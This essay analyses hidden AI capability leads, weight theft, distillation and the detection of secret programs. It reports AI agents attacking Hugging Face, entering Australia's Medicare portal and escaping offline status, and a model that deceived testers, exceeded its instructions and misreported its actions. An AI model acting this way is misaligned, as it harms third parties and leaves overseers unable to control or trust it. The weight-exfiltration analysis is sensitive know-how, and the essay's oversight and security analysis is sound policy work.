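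Astral Codex Ten concedes that the plan will stop working once university-sized computers can train a dangerous model, because anyone could hide a few of those computers and counting chips would no longer be enough.

A rival might still discover a covert AI project when its owner tried to use the results. If a government wanted its AI to design robots and build weapons in large numbers, it would need factories that a rival could see. Cyberattacks would not require factories, since the AI could carry them out from the same hidden site.

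## How far are AI capabilities ahead of what has been disclosed?

Outsiders judge an AI developer mainly by the models it releases. In the best-documented cases of 2026, leading American developers had a stronger model in internal use or testing for weeks or months before ordinary customers could use anything comparable. They also built models they decided not to release. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, so there may be longer, undisclosed gaps.

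### Why the best model stays inside

Developers have to test a new model before selling it, and their staff usually start using it in the meantime. OpenAI's employees had GPT-6 Astra "weeks before launch", according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. The company's engineers used the model to find a memory problem that was slowing down its coding product.

Some customers also get access to more of a model's capabilities than others. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards and is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which is for trusted partners (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who tests only the public version may underestimate what the model can do without those safeguards.

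A safety hold can widen the gap if it delays a release, because the developer's staff keep the stronger model while the public waits. A hold on training leaves the gap unchanged because the stronger model doesn't exist yet. OpenAI used both kinds of hold in the summer of 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

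Commercial secrecy adds to the gap because describing an unreleased model in detail may help a developer's competitors. Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report only in redacted form.

### Five cases from 2026

| Model | Earliest known internal use or test | Disclosure | Wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | February 24 | April 7 | Partners only; Fable 5, a later model, in June |
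| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | In training by about late July | August 7 | From September 3 |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | Not public | August | Not known |
| Mathematics model (OpenAI) | Not public | September | None by October 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Not public | September 28 | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |

The dates are clearest for Claude Mythos Preview. According to its system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks, early signs in training suggested very strong capabilities, so Anthropic ran a 24-hour review before making the model widely available to its staff on February 24. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic published the card on April 7, six weeks after internal use began, and gave the model to a small number of partners for cyber defense. The general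 public did not get Fable 5 until June, about three and a half months after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview.

OpenAI disclosed Astra's abilities much faster. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1. Two days later, the company began releasing the model to a limited set of organizations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It reserved the most advanced cyber features for a small group of testers.

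OpenAI had Astra for longer than the 27 days between the model's disclosure and release. OpenAI says it paused some of Astra's training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, so training must have begun by about then. Astra was OpenAI's largest training run so far and used more than 100,000 chips in Texas, so outsiders could see the data center long before they knew how good the model was.

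GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of a hidden lead. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but held it back. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes exceeded its instructions and misreported what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. A company may therefore hold back a model because it behaves worse, whether or not it is much more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a replacement seven weeks later.

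The mathematics model is unusual because outsiders can check its work without using it. On October 6, according to The Next Web, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, the one behind its September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the papers came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. OpenAI warned that the papers without Lean proofs could contain errors. A verified proof is very good evidence that a result is correct, but it doesn't show how much people helped, how often the model failed or how much computing it needed.

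In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) describes as an internal model that outperformed Mythos 5. Two weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and described it, along with its public version, as the company's strongest released model for cyber tasks. Model 2 may have been an early version of Mythos 5.1 or a different model.

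The newest claims are larger and harder to check. On November 24, Axios reported interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian summary of the report, employees said that the companies' next models surpassed every released system in mathematics, science and AI research but were harder to control, and that some might never be released. Exame also reports that a mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that communities around the Lean proof assistant said they had verified the proof.

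Both companies had reason to impress investors that month, because Anthropic was about to list its shares and OpenAI was raising money. Talk of a model too powerful to release may exaggerate what exists, as Khrushchev's boasts about missiles did. But the employees also described control problems, which are unlikely to impress investors, and neither company announced that it would stop releasing models.

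### When developers learn late

A developer can misjudge its own model in either direction. Anthropic acknowledged finding oversights late in its testing of Mythos Preview that could have led it to underestimate the model. Many of its tests had become too easy to measure further progress, so it relied more on staff opinions, which could be too generous. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic's finding that early claims of major research contributions by the model "have not held up".

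Developers may also not know what their models have already done. In June, OpenAI agents entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September. So for about two of the roughly three months before it told the government, OpenAI could not have given a warning.

One reason for such delays is that OpenAI's monitoring had gaps. The company wrote in August that it had concentrated on monitoring internal use of its frontier models and their reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered all work with tools. With closer monitoring, it caught a later incident much sooner. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The public learned of the incident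 on September 25.

### How governments reacted to Mythos

The main surprise about Mythos Preview was its performance. Governments knew that Anthropic was working on stronger models, but the model's gains were above the previous trend, so anyone who extrapolated from earlier models would have guessed too low. Anthropic let outside groups, including government organizations, test the model and used their results in its risk assessment. Some officials may therefore have known about the gains before the public did, but ministers and senior advisers may not have.

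The White House reacted strongly, and within a few months officials had moved from watching frontier model releases to controlling them. *China's Mythos Moment*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes the result as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". In effect, American developers now needed the government's approval before they released a frontier model.

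China's response was less clear. In early July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Yet the Chinese developer Moonshot then released a powerful model, Kimi K3, apparently without close scrutiny. President Xi Jinping praised openness in a speech but called for better control of AI risks.

### A Chinese model known only by rumor

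A co-founder of Z.ai, another Chinese developer, predicted in June that China would match Mythos before the end of the year. ChinaTalk imagines three ways in which that could happen, using a fictional Z.ai model:

- Z.ai publishes the weights within hours, and security specialists discover days later that the model can find unknown software flaws.
- Ministries and large state companies get access first, trusted private companies follow, and the public eventually gets a restricted version.
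- The government keeps the full model for itself, and foreigners hear only rumors about its power.

In the last scenario, Z.ai still sells a weakened model and looks like a normal company. Reporters learn of its deal with the government, but nobody can prove that the secret version is exceptional until cyberattacks increase in countries with weaker defenses. The public model works as a cover, much as Biopreparat's vaccines did, so a rival can test it thoroughly and still misjudge what the government has.

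Four ChinaTalk writers put the chance of this scenario at 10, 15, 20 and 45 percent. The writer who thought it most likely pointed to China's secret nuclear and missile programs and to the difficulty of knowing which chips a data center holds. But she also thought the government would find it hard to assemble top AI researchers in secret, because they form a small, close-knit group and many have experience abroad. Her colleagues doubted that the state would risk slowing a private industry that had done so well without it.

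These are guesses about a fictional model, and their range shows how little evidence the writers had. The writers still agree that the outcome is plausible enough to prepare for.

### What developers must reveal

Current laws require developers to reveal more about their procedures than about particular internal models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. But according to IFP, developers have almost no legal duty to tell the public how much better their internal models are than their released ones, or how much research the internal models do.

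SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A model could go from first internal use to release within three months, as Astra may have done. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, but the law defines these incidents narrowly. IFP concludes that neither state's law would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack on Hugging Face.

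The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will exceed 10^25 training operations. But the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, so a model meant only for internal research could fall outside its main requirements.

Testing agreements have a similar weakness. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US government's AI testing center access to major new models before and after their public release. Such agreements are voluntary, and because they are tied to release, they give the government little information about a model that a company does not plan to release. A company may still choose to share one, and OpenAI promised on August 7 that government agencies would test Astra.

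Independent evaluators see more than the public does, but only what companies allow. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta about the risk of losing control of their models. One of its evaluators writes in Planned Obsolescence, a blog, that METR had to show how each question related to that risk and could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. The companies could redact their answers, and for months only a few METR employees could discuss them. An evaluator under these limits can investigate a known concern but will probably miss a capability nobody thought to ask about.

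Several American proposals would give the government earlier notice. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require confidential reports to the Commerce Department on the risks of internal models and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours. Another bill would require developers to report any internal model that shows, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on November 30. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei proposed having companies assess the risks before they begin training or internal use and giving regulators the power to stop either one.

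### Do a few months matter?

A private lead of a few months is modest for most purposes, because competitors catch up quickly and a company or government needs time to put a better model to use. In *Anthropic Readies Model That Reads Users' Intentions Better*, Palazzolo counted more than a dozen new models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the month before October 19. At that pace, an unreleased model can soon look ordinary.

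One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. IFP cites an estimate that this length doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the six weeks before Mythos Preview was disclosed correspond to tasks about 15 percent longer, and the three and a half months before Fable 5 to tasks about 40 percent longer. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time closer to four months, which raises those figures to about 27 and 80 percent. These averages understate the advantage when a model makes a sudden jump, as Mythos Preview did.

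In cyber operations, a lead of even a few weeks can be valuable. A government with the only model that can find certain flaws could break into many systems before their owners fixed them, and keep that access after its rivals caught up.

Automated AI research is the strongest reason to think that a few months could matter much more in future. If a model speeds up research, its owner can use it to build the next one while everyone else works at the old pace. Anthropic's threshold for concern is a model that compresses two years of progress into one. Three and a half months of exclusive use of such a model would produce as much progress as seven months at the old pace. If the model made research ten times as fast, the same period would produce almost three years of progress, far more than the usual estimates of the American lead over China.

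Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not reached this threshold and attributed its unusual gains to human research, although it was less confident of this than for any earlier model. The evidence since then is mixed. According to IFP, Anthropic's measurements suggest that capabilities began to grow faster with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent measurements showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. IFP also cites an experiment in which Anthropic's models improved results on an open AI safety problem by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. This shows that models can do useful research, but a gain on one problem may not speed up a whole company much.

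Anthropic now treats the first days of internal use as a distinct risk. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones.

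Outsiders usually work out such gaps from released models, so the real lead depends on how long each side keeps its models to itself:

real lead = apparent lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

A model's release delay is the time between its first internal use and its release. Suppose Chinese models are released six months after comparable American ones. If the American developer used its model internally for three months before release and the Chinese developer for only one, the real American lead is eight months. If the Chinese developer instead held its model back for six months, the real lead is three months. Chinese developers have mostly released their best models quickly, so release dates probably understate the American lead for now. They could come to overstate it, without any change in Chinese research, if Beijing decided to keep the next strong model for its own use.

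## How much of a lead can theft remove?

A country behind in a technology can catch up faster by stealing the leader's work. The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-documented case. The most important spy confessed, both sides have released records, and historians have estimated how much time the theft saved.

### What the atomic spies passed on

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist working in Britain, offered to spy for Soviet intelligence in late 1941. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, he soon began passing on British atomic research. In 1944 he joined the British delegation at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the American bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that he confessed in January 1950 to giving the Soviet Union secrets about weapons the laboratory developed during and shortly after the war.

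Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, separately told Soviet intelligence about the same plutonium bomb. Some of the atomic spies were communists. Others thought nuclear war would be less likely if no country had a monopoly on the weapon, as the historian John Earl Haynes explains in Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*.

The stolen information mainly helped Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet program, who said it had provided "very important guidelines for our research" (Carnegie Corporation, 1995). In the 1990s some former Soviet intelligence officers claimed most of the credit for the bomb, and the scientists angrily published the secret record to show what they had done themselves. According to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, they admitted that espionage had kept them off false trails, but it had left them many questions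 to solve. The first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy of the American one. Soviet physicists were working on a better design of their own, which they tested in 1951, but they copied the American design first because they knew it worked.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviets are fairly close. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. Burr (2009) also says that espionage saved a year or two, relying on the historian David Holloway, whose view the Carnegie Corporation describes more loosely as months or even years. History Today mentions a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. All of these are judgments about how long the Soviet program would have taken without the stolen information,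 which nobody can observe.

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own 49 months later, in August 1949. If espionage saved the Soviets between six months and two years, the American lead would otherwise have been 55 to 73 months, and the theft removed between a tenth and a third of it.

### Why American analysts expected the bomb in 1953

In October 1946 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have an atomic bomb sometime between 1950 and 1953. Steury notes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005) that the forecast then became more precise and less accurate. In July 1948 the CIA's director sent Truman the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1950 as a "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the most probable one. Steury writes that this forecast last appeared on August 24, 1949, five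 days before the first Soviet test. But Burr cites a paper that repeated it on September 20, three weeks after the test.

The analysts' main reason was that prewar geological surveys suggested the Soviet Union had very little good uranium ore. The analysts had no direct evidence of the deposits in the Urals that the Soviets were mining by 1946. They also believed that Western export controls were holding back the Soviet program.

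The analysts had a good indirect clue. A source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of distilled calcium a month for the Soviet Union. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no likely use except to extract uranium metal from ore, and this much could have yielded up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts noticed that, by their estimate, the Soviet Union had too little ore for such a large project, and they trusted the estimate.

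Their confidence about uranium also led them to judge that the shortage of ore would cancel out any help the Soviet Union got from spies or captured German scientists. They also based their timetable on the American project, whose scientists had not known in advance that a bomb would work.

The mid-1953 forecast for a Soviet bomb was about 46 months too late. Even if spies saved the Soviet Union two years, it would have tested a bomb without them by about August 1951, still nearly two years before the forecast date. Theft therefore explains at most about half of the error, and the misjudgment about uranium probably explains much of the rest.

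### How the United States found out

On September 3, 1949, an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska with filters to catch radioactive debris. Technicians found traces of radioactivity on the filters. It was the detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the first 111. More flights collected more samples, and the Navy found debris in rainwater. Scientists concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August, and Truman announced it on September 23.

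Burr writes that the Soviet leaders were probably stunned. They had wanted to hide the test so that the United States would not speed up its weapons work, and they did not know it could detect one. The detection network had operated routinely only since that spring, so the United States might have missed a test a year earlier. Spies at the British Embassy later told the Soviet Union how the Americans had detected the test.

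A rival could use a stolen AI model for a long time without the victim noticing, because running it produces no such debris and uses the same kinds of chips and buildings as any other AI work.

### What stolen model weights would give a rival

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but the Soviets still had to mine the uranium, build the reactors and make the plutonium. Model weights are a finished product, so a thief with suitable chips could run the model almost at once, remove its safeguards and adapt it to other uses. The model might even be one the developer had never released.

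Running a single copy of a stolen model does not take much hardware. If the model's weights consist of a trillion numbers, called parameters, and each takes up two bytes, the file is 2 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 chips could hold the weights, and a few dozen could run the model.

Running the stolen model on a large scale takes many chips, which the theft does not supply. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips could run roughly a tenth as many copies. That might be plenty for finding flaws in software, but it would be a serious handicap in automating AI research, where the number of copies and experiments matters.

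The weights also don't include the training data, the training methods or the record of failed experiments. A rival who stole them would have one very good model but wouldn't know how to make the next. An insider like Fuchs could explain the methods too, which might help the rival more than the weights in the long run.

### A worked example

Suppose a rival is 12 months behind and steals a model that the leader finished one month ago. The gap falls to one month. From then on, the rival advances at 0.6 of the leader's pace, so it falls behind by another 0.4 months every month. If r is the rival's pace as a share of the leader's and t is the number of months since the theft, then:

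gap = 1 + (1 − r)t

After a year the gap is 1 + 0.4 × 12, or 5.8 months. After 27.5 months it is back to 12 months. The table shows the results for other paces.

| Rival's pace (leader = 1) | Gap after one year | Time until the gap is 12 months again |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 months | Never |
| 0.8 | 3.4 months | 55 months |
| 0.6 | 5.8 months | 27.5 months |
| 0.4 | 8.2 months | 18.3 months |
| 0.2 | 10.6 months | 13.8 months |

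The rival still benefits from the theft after the gap has returned to 12 months. Without the theft, a rival advancing at 0.6 of the leader's pace would be 23 months behind by then. In this simple model, one theft permanently leaves the gap 11 months smaller than it would otherwise have been.

The example measures how long ago the leader had the capability that the rival has now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level, and it is longer than the backward-looking gap if the rival progresses more slowly than the leader did. At 0.6 of the leader's pace, a rival needs 9.7 months to cover 5.8 months of the leader's progress. A government planning ahead needs the forward-looking gap, but it has to guess the rival's pace to calculate it.

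A 12-month starting gap is rather large for the United States and China. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If the gap starts at seven months, the theft saves only six months, and the gap returns to seven after 15 months.

The weakest assumption is the rival's pace after the theft. If a rival has stayed 12 months behind for years, it has matched the leader's pace, so it isn't obvious why it should slow to 0.6 times that pace. One reason is that it may have been advancing partly by copying, and a rival only a month behind has little left to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* similarly argues that replicating the leaders' innovations or training on their outputs mainly helps developers with less computing power catch up, and that they can overtake only by innovating faster.

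On the other hand, the stolen model might speed up the rival's own research, but it would speed up the leader's too. If both sides' research doubled in speed, the rival would still move at 0.6 times the leader's pace, but after a year it would be behind by 10.6 months of progress at the old rate. A model that automates research would therefore be very valuable to steal, but the side with more chips could make better use of it.

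The formula also leaves out the time needed to copy the weights and get the model running, and the leader's response. A leader that discovers the theft may speed up, or may slow down while it improves its security. Repeated theft would change the result most. If the rival in the example stole a month-old model every year, the gap would never exceed 5.8 months and would average 3.4 months.

### How exposed are the weights?

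In 2025 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security, warned that Chinese spies could get into every American AI data center. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes the findings from a redacted version of the report. During a year of research, Gladstone's team visited a large American company's data center with former special forces members who specialized in cyberespionage. Interviewees told the team of one case in which attackers had stolen intellectual property from such a site. A former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses that could let a state steal model weights, and said one had stayed unfixed for months after someone reported it internally. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated.

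This is good evidence that insiders were worried, but weak evidence that anyone stole weights. The account is second-hand and does not name the company, the thief or what they took. Gladstone also sells advice on such risks. But Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who was not involved, agreed that Chinese intelligence outmatched the companies' defenses. Gladstone's sources said that security had improved over the previous year but was still far too weak to stop a state.

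Nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The closest recent case is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the intruders took billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. Fireworks blamed the first breach on a criminal group seeking money. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, the company listed model weights among the compromised data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that mentions partially created models. Fireworks offers developers open models, whose original weights anyone can download, so the compromised weights most likely belonged to versions that customers had adapted.

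The lack of a confirmed theft is only mildly reassuring. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice, and neither the thief nor the victim has much reason to announce the theft. Fuchs spied for years before the United States found out, and he confessed only after the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a type of data center for inference (running finished models) that could protect weights even from the most capable states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. Engineers would also check mathematically that critical components do exactly what they should. RAND thinks such centers could be built now with proven technology.

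The secure centers would have limited connections, fixed software and tight restrictions on who could enter. RAND therefore recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and they would suit an ordinary chatbot service poorly. They would also protect a model only if no rival had copied its weights before they arrived, for example from the developer's training site.

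### Slowing the copy

A simpler defense is to limit how fast data can leave the data center. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had introduced such limits. They work because model weights take up far more space than text. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of one of Meta's published 70-billion-parameter models take up 140 gigabytes. The table compares that with a trillion-parameter model.

| Limit on outgoing data | 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
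|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 2 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 10 megabytes per second | 4 hours | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabyte per second | 39 hours | 23 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 16 days | 7.6 months |

A busy service can't use the lowest limits on outgoing data, because it has to send answers to its customers. Models write in tokens, word fragments that average about four characters in English. A data center that produces a million tokens per second must therefore send out about 4 megabytes per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could steal a trillion-parameter model in under six days.

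A limit on outgoing data thus mainly gives the developer time to notice a theft. A delay of a few weeks hardly matters to a rival that stands to gain 11 months, but it may matter a lot if someone is watching the traffic. A thief could shorten the delay by compressing the weights, and the limit would not stop an insider who walks out with a storage drive.

### The distillation accusations

A rival can also use distillation to copy part of a model's capability without obtaining its weights. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI told a US House committee on February 12, 2026, that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models in this way.

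Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific DeepSeek researchers. It caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

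The US government soon made similar charges. On April 23 a White House memo blamed mainly Chinese groups for "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to Anthropic's list in a joint advisory. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

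Anthropic gives specific evidence and says that other companies saw some of the same activity. But it has not published the underlying records, and it has an interest in the result because it supports export controls and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. The advisory is probably not fully independent confirmation. Its account of MiniMax's switch within 24 hours closely matches Anthropic's, which suggests the agencies relied partly on what the companies told them.

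SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offer no direct evidence for their claim that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

Timing also limits what the advisory can explain about DeepSeek. According to SecureWorld's summary, DeepSeek's campaign helped train V3 and R1, and its targets included Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4. But DeepSeek released both V3 and R1 before any of those three models came out, so their outputs may have improved later versions but can't have contributed to the release that shocked investors. Some versions of GPT-4, which was also on the list, were available in time.

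The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to contain Chinese developers. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai argues that the White House wants to keep access to frontier AI aligned with American interests. None of these replies addresses the account records.

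Critics also call the American companies hypocritical, because writers and artists are suing them for training on copyrighted work. Tom's Hardware also cites a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used a Moonshot model to generate early training data. These points bear on whether distillation is unfair, but they don't affect how much of the American lead it removes.

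### How much capability does distillation transfer?

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to their value. DeepSeek's 150,000 could make a difference if they were good, even though they are a tiny amount of text compared with the trillions of tokens in a frontier model's initial training. Developers use much smaller sets of examples in the later stages, where a model learns to reason and follow instructions. DeepSeek has said that it used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models.

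*The Distillation Game* (2026) measured the effect on a small scale. It trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on worked solutions from commercial OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, and compared the results with training on only the questions and final answers.

| Test | Untrained | Questions and answers only | Worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 0.8% | 3.4% | 52–55% |
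| MATH (competition problems) | 1.0% | 11.3% | 12–16% |

The worked solutions helped a great deal on the easy problems but only slightly on the hard ones. Even the large gain probably overstates how much new ability the model acquired. Meta's instruction-trained version of the same model scores about 78 percent on GSM8K, so the basic model must already have had much of the ability and needed to learn how to use it. Moonshot and DeepSeek start with far stronger models, so these percentages don't carry over to them. The results do suggest that distillation works best for skills within the student model's reach.

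*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that outputs from frontier models are a very useful start for training a model to reason, but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. On this view, losing access to them would not hamper Chinese developers much. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that distillation originally meant training a student model to match all the probabilities a teacher model assigned to possible answers. Chinese developers usually see only the teacher's text, which carries less information, so what they do is closer to generating synthetic training data.

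The White House memo also described the benefit as limited, saying that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. If he is right, distilled models can sometimes beat the originals, but something other than distillation must have made them better.

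The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of Chinese strategy therefore goes further than the public evidence. The evidence shows that Chinese developers collected a lot of data and wanted particular skills, especially coding and the use of software tools, but not how good their models would have been without that data. The average gap of seven months already reflects any help from distillation.

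In the worked example, stealing weights cuts the gap once, while distillation would raise the rival's pace. If distillation raised that pace from 0.6 to 0.8 of the leader's, the rival would need 55 months to gain as much as it would from the single theft. Distillation also works only on models that the leader lets customers use, so keeping a model internal protects it from distillation but not from theft.

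American developers are now trying to cut off this access, which may help settle the argument. If the agencies are right, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind once their developers can no longer get the outputs. If the gap stays about the same, distillation probably helped only a little, unless Chinese developers have found other ways to get the data. Tom's Hardware reports that some already buy records of other people's conversations with American models.

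## What should a state conclude and do when it sees no rival program?

When a state looks for a rival's hidden program and finds nothing, either there is no program or the search missed it. The state can't know which, but it can estimate how likely each is and decide whether it is sure enough to rely on its apparent lead.

### How much a failed search is worth

Bayes's rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how far new evidence should change a belief. Let h be the probability, before the search, that the rival has a hidden program. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the state would have noticed the program by now if it existed. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of a hidden program is:

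h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)]

Suppose that h is 0.3 (all numbers in this example are illustrative) and imagine 1,000 such searches. In 300 of them, the rival has a program. If d is 0.8, the searches miss 60 of these programs, and they also find nothing in the 700 cases without a program. A program therefore exists in 60 of the 760 cases where the search found nothing, a probability of about 0.08. If d is only 0.4, the searches miss 180 programs and the probability is about 0.20.

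| Probability before the search (h) | After a failed search, d = 0.4 | d = 0.8 | d = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

A state can only estimate h. From 1960 to 1966, American estimates that a country would not seek nuclear weapons were wrong about one time in eight, but most of those countries had little to hide. A state's own laboratories may be a better guide. The National Academies committee repeats Michael Handel's account of metal chaff, which confuses radar. Germany tested chaff in the Second World War but stopped because it feared Britain would find out and develop a countermeasure. Britain developed chaff anyway and used it against German radar. Handel concluded that a state should assume its enemy knows as much as it does. This is sensible advice for judging what a rival can do, but a state that also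 expects the rival to use the same methods may miss a program like Iraq's, which used electromagnets to enrich uranium.

The detection probability is also hard to estimate, and it applies only to the kind of program the state was looking for. Bar describes a "streetlight effect", in which an intelligence service asks for information about the threats it already knows, receives it, and becomes more confident that it is looking in the right place. A search for huge data centers might have a 0.95 probability of detecting one, but a probability close to zero of detecting a cluster of chips inside a factory. The result also goes out of date, because the rival may start a program the day after the search ends.

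A state that isn't sure of d can use its average. If it thinks 0.4 and 0.8 are equally likely, it should use 0.6, which leaves a probability of about 0.15.

### Sources that share an assumption

A government rarely relies on one source. When satellites, intercepted messages and spies all find nothing, the combined evidence may be weaker than it seems if they all depend on the same assumption.

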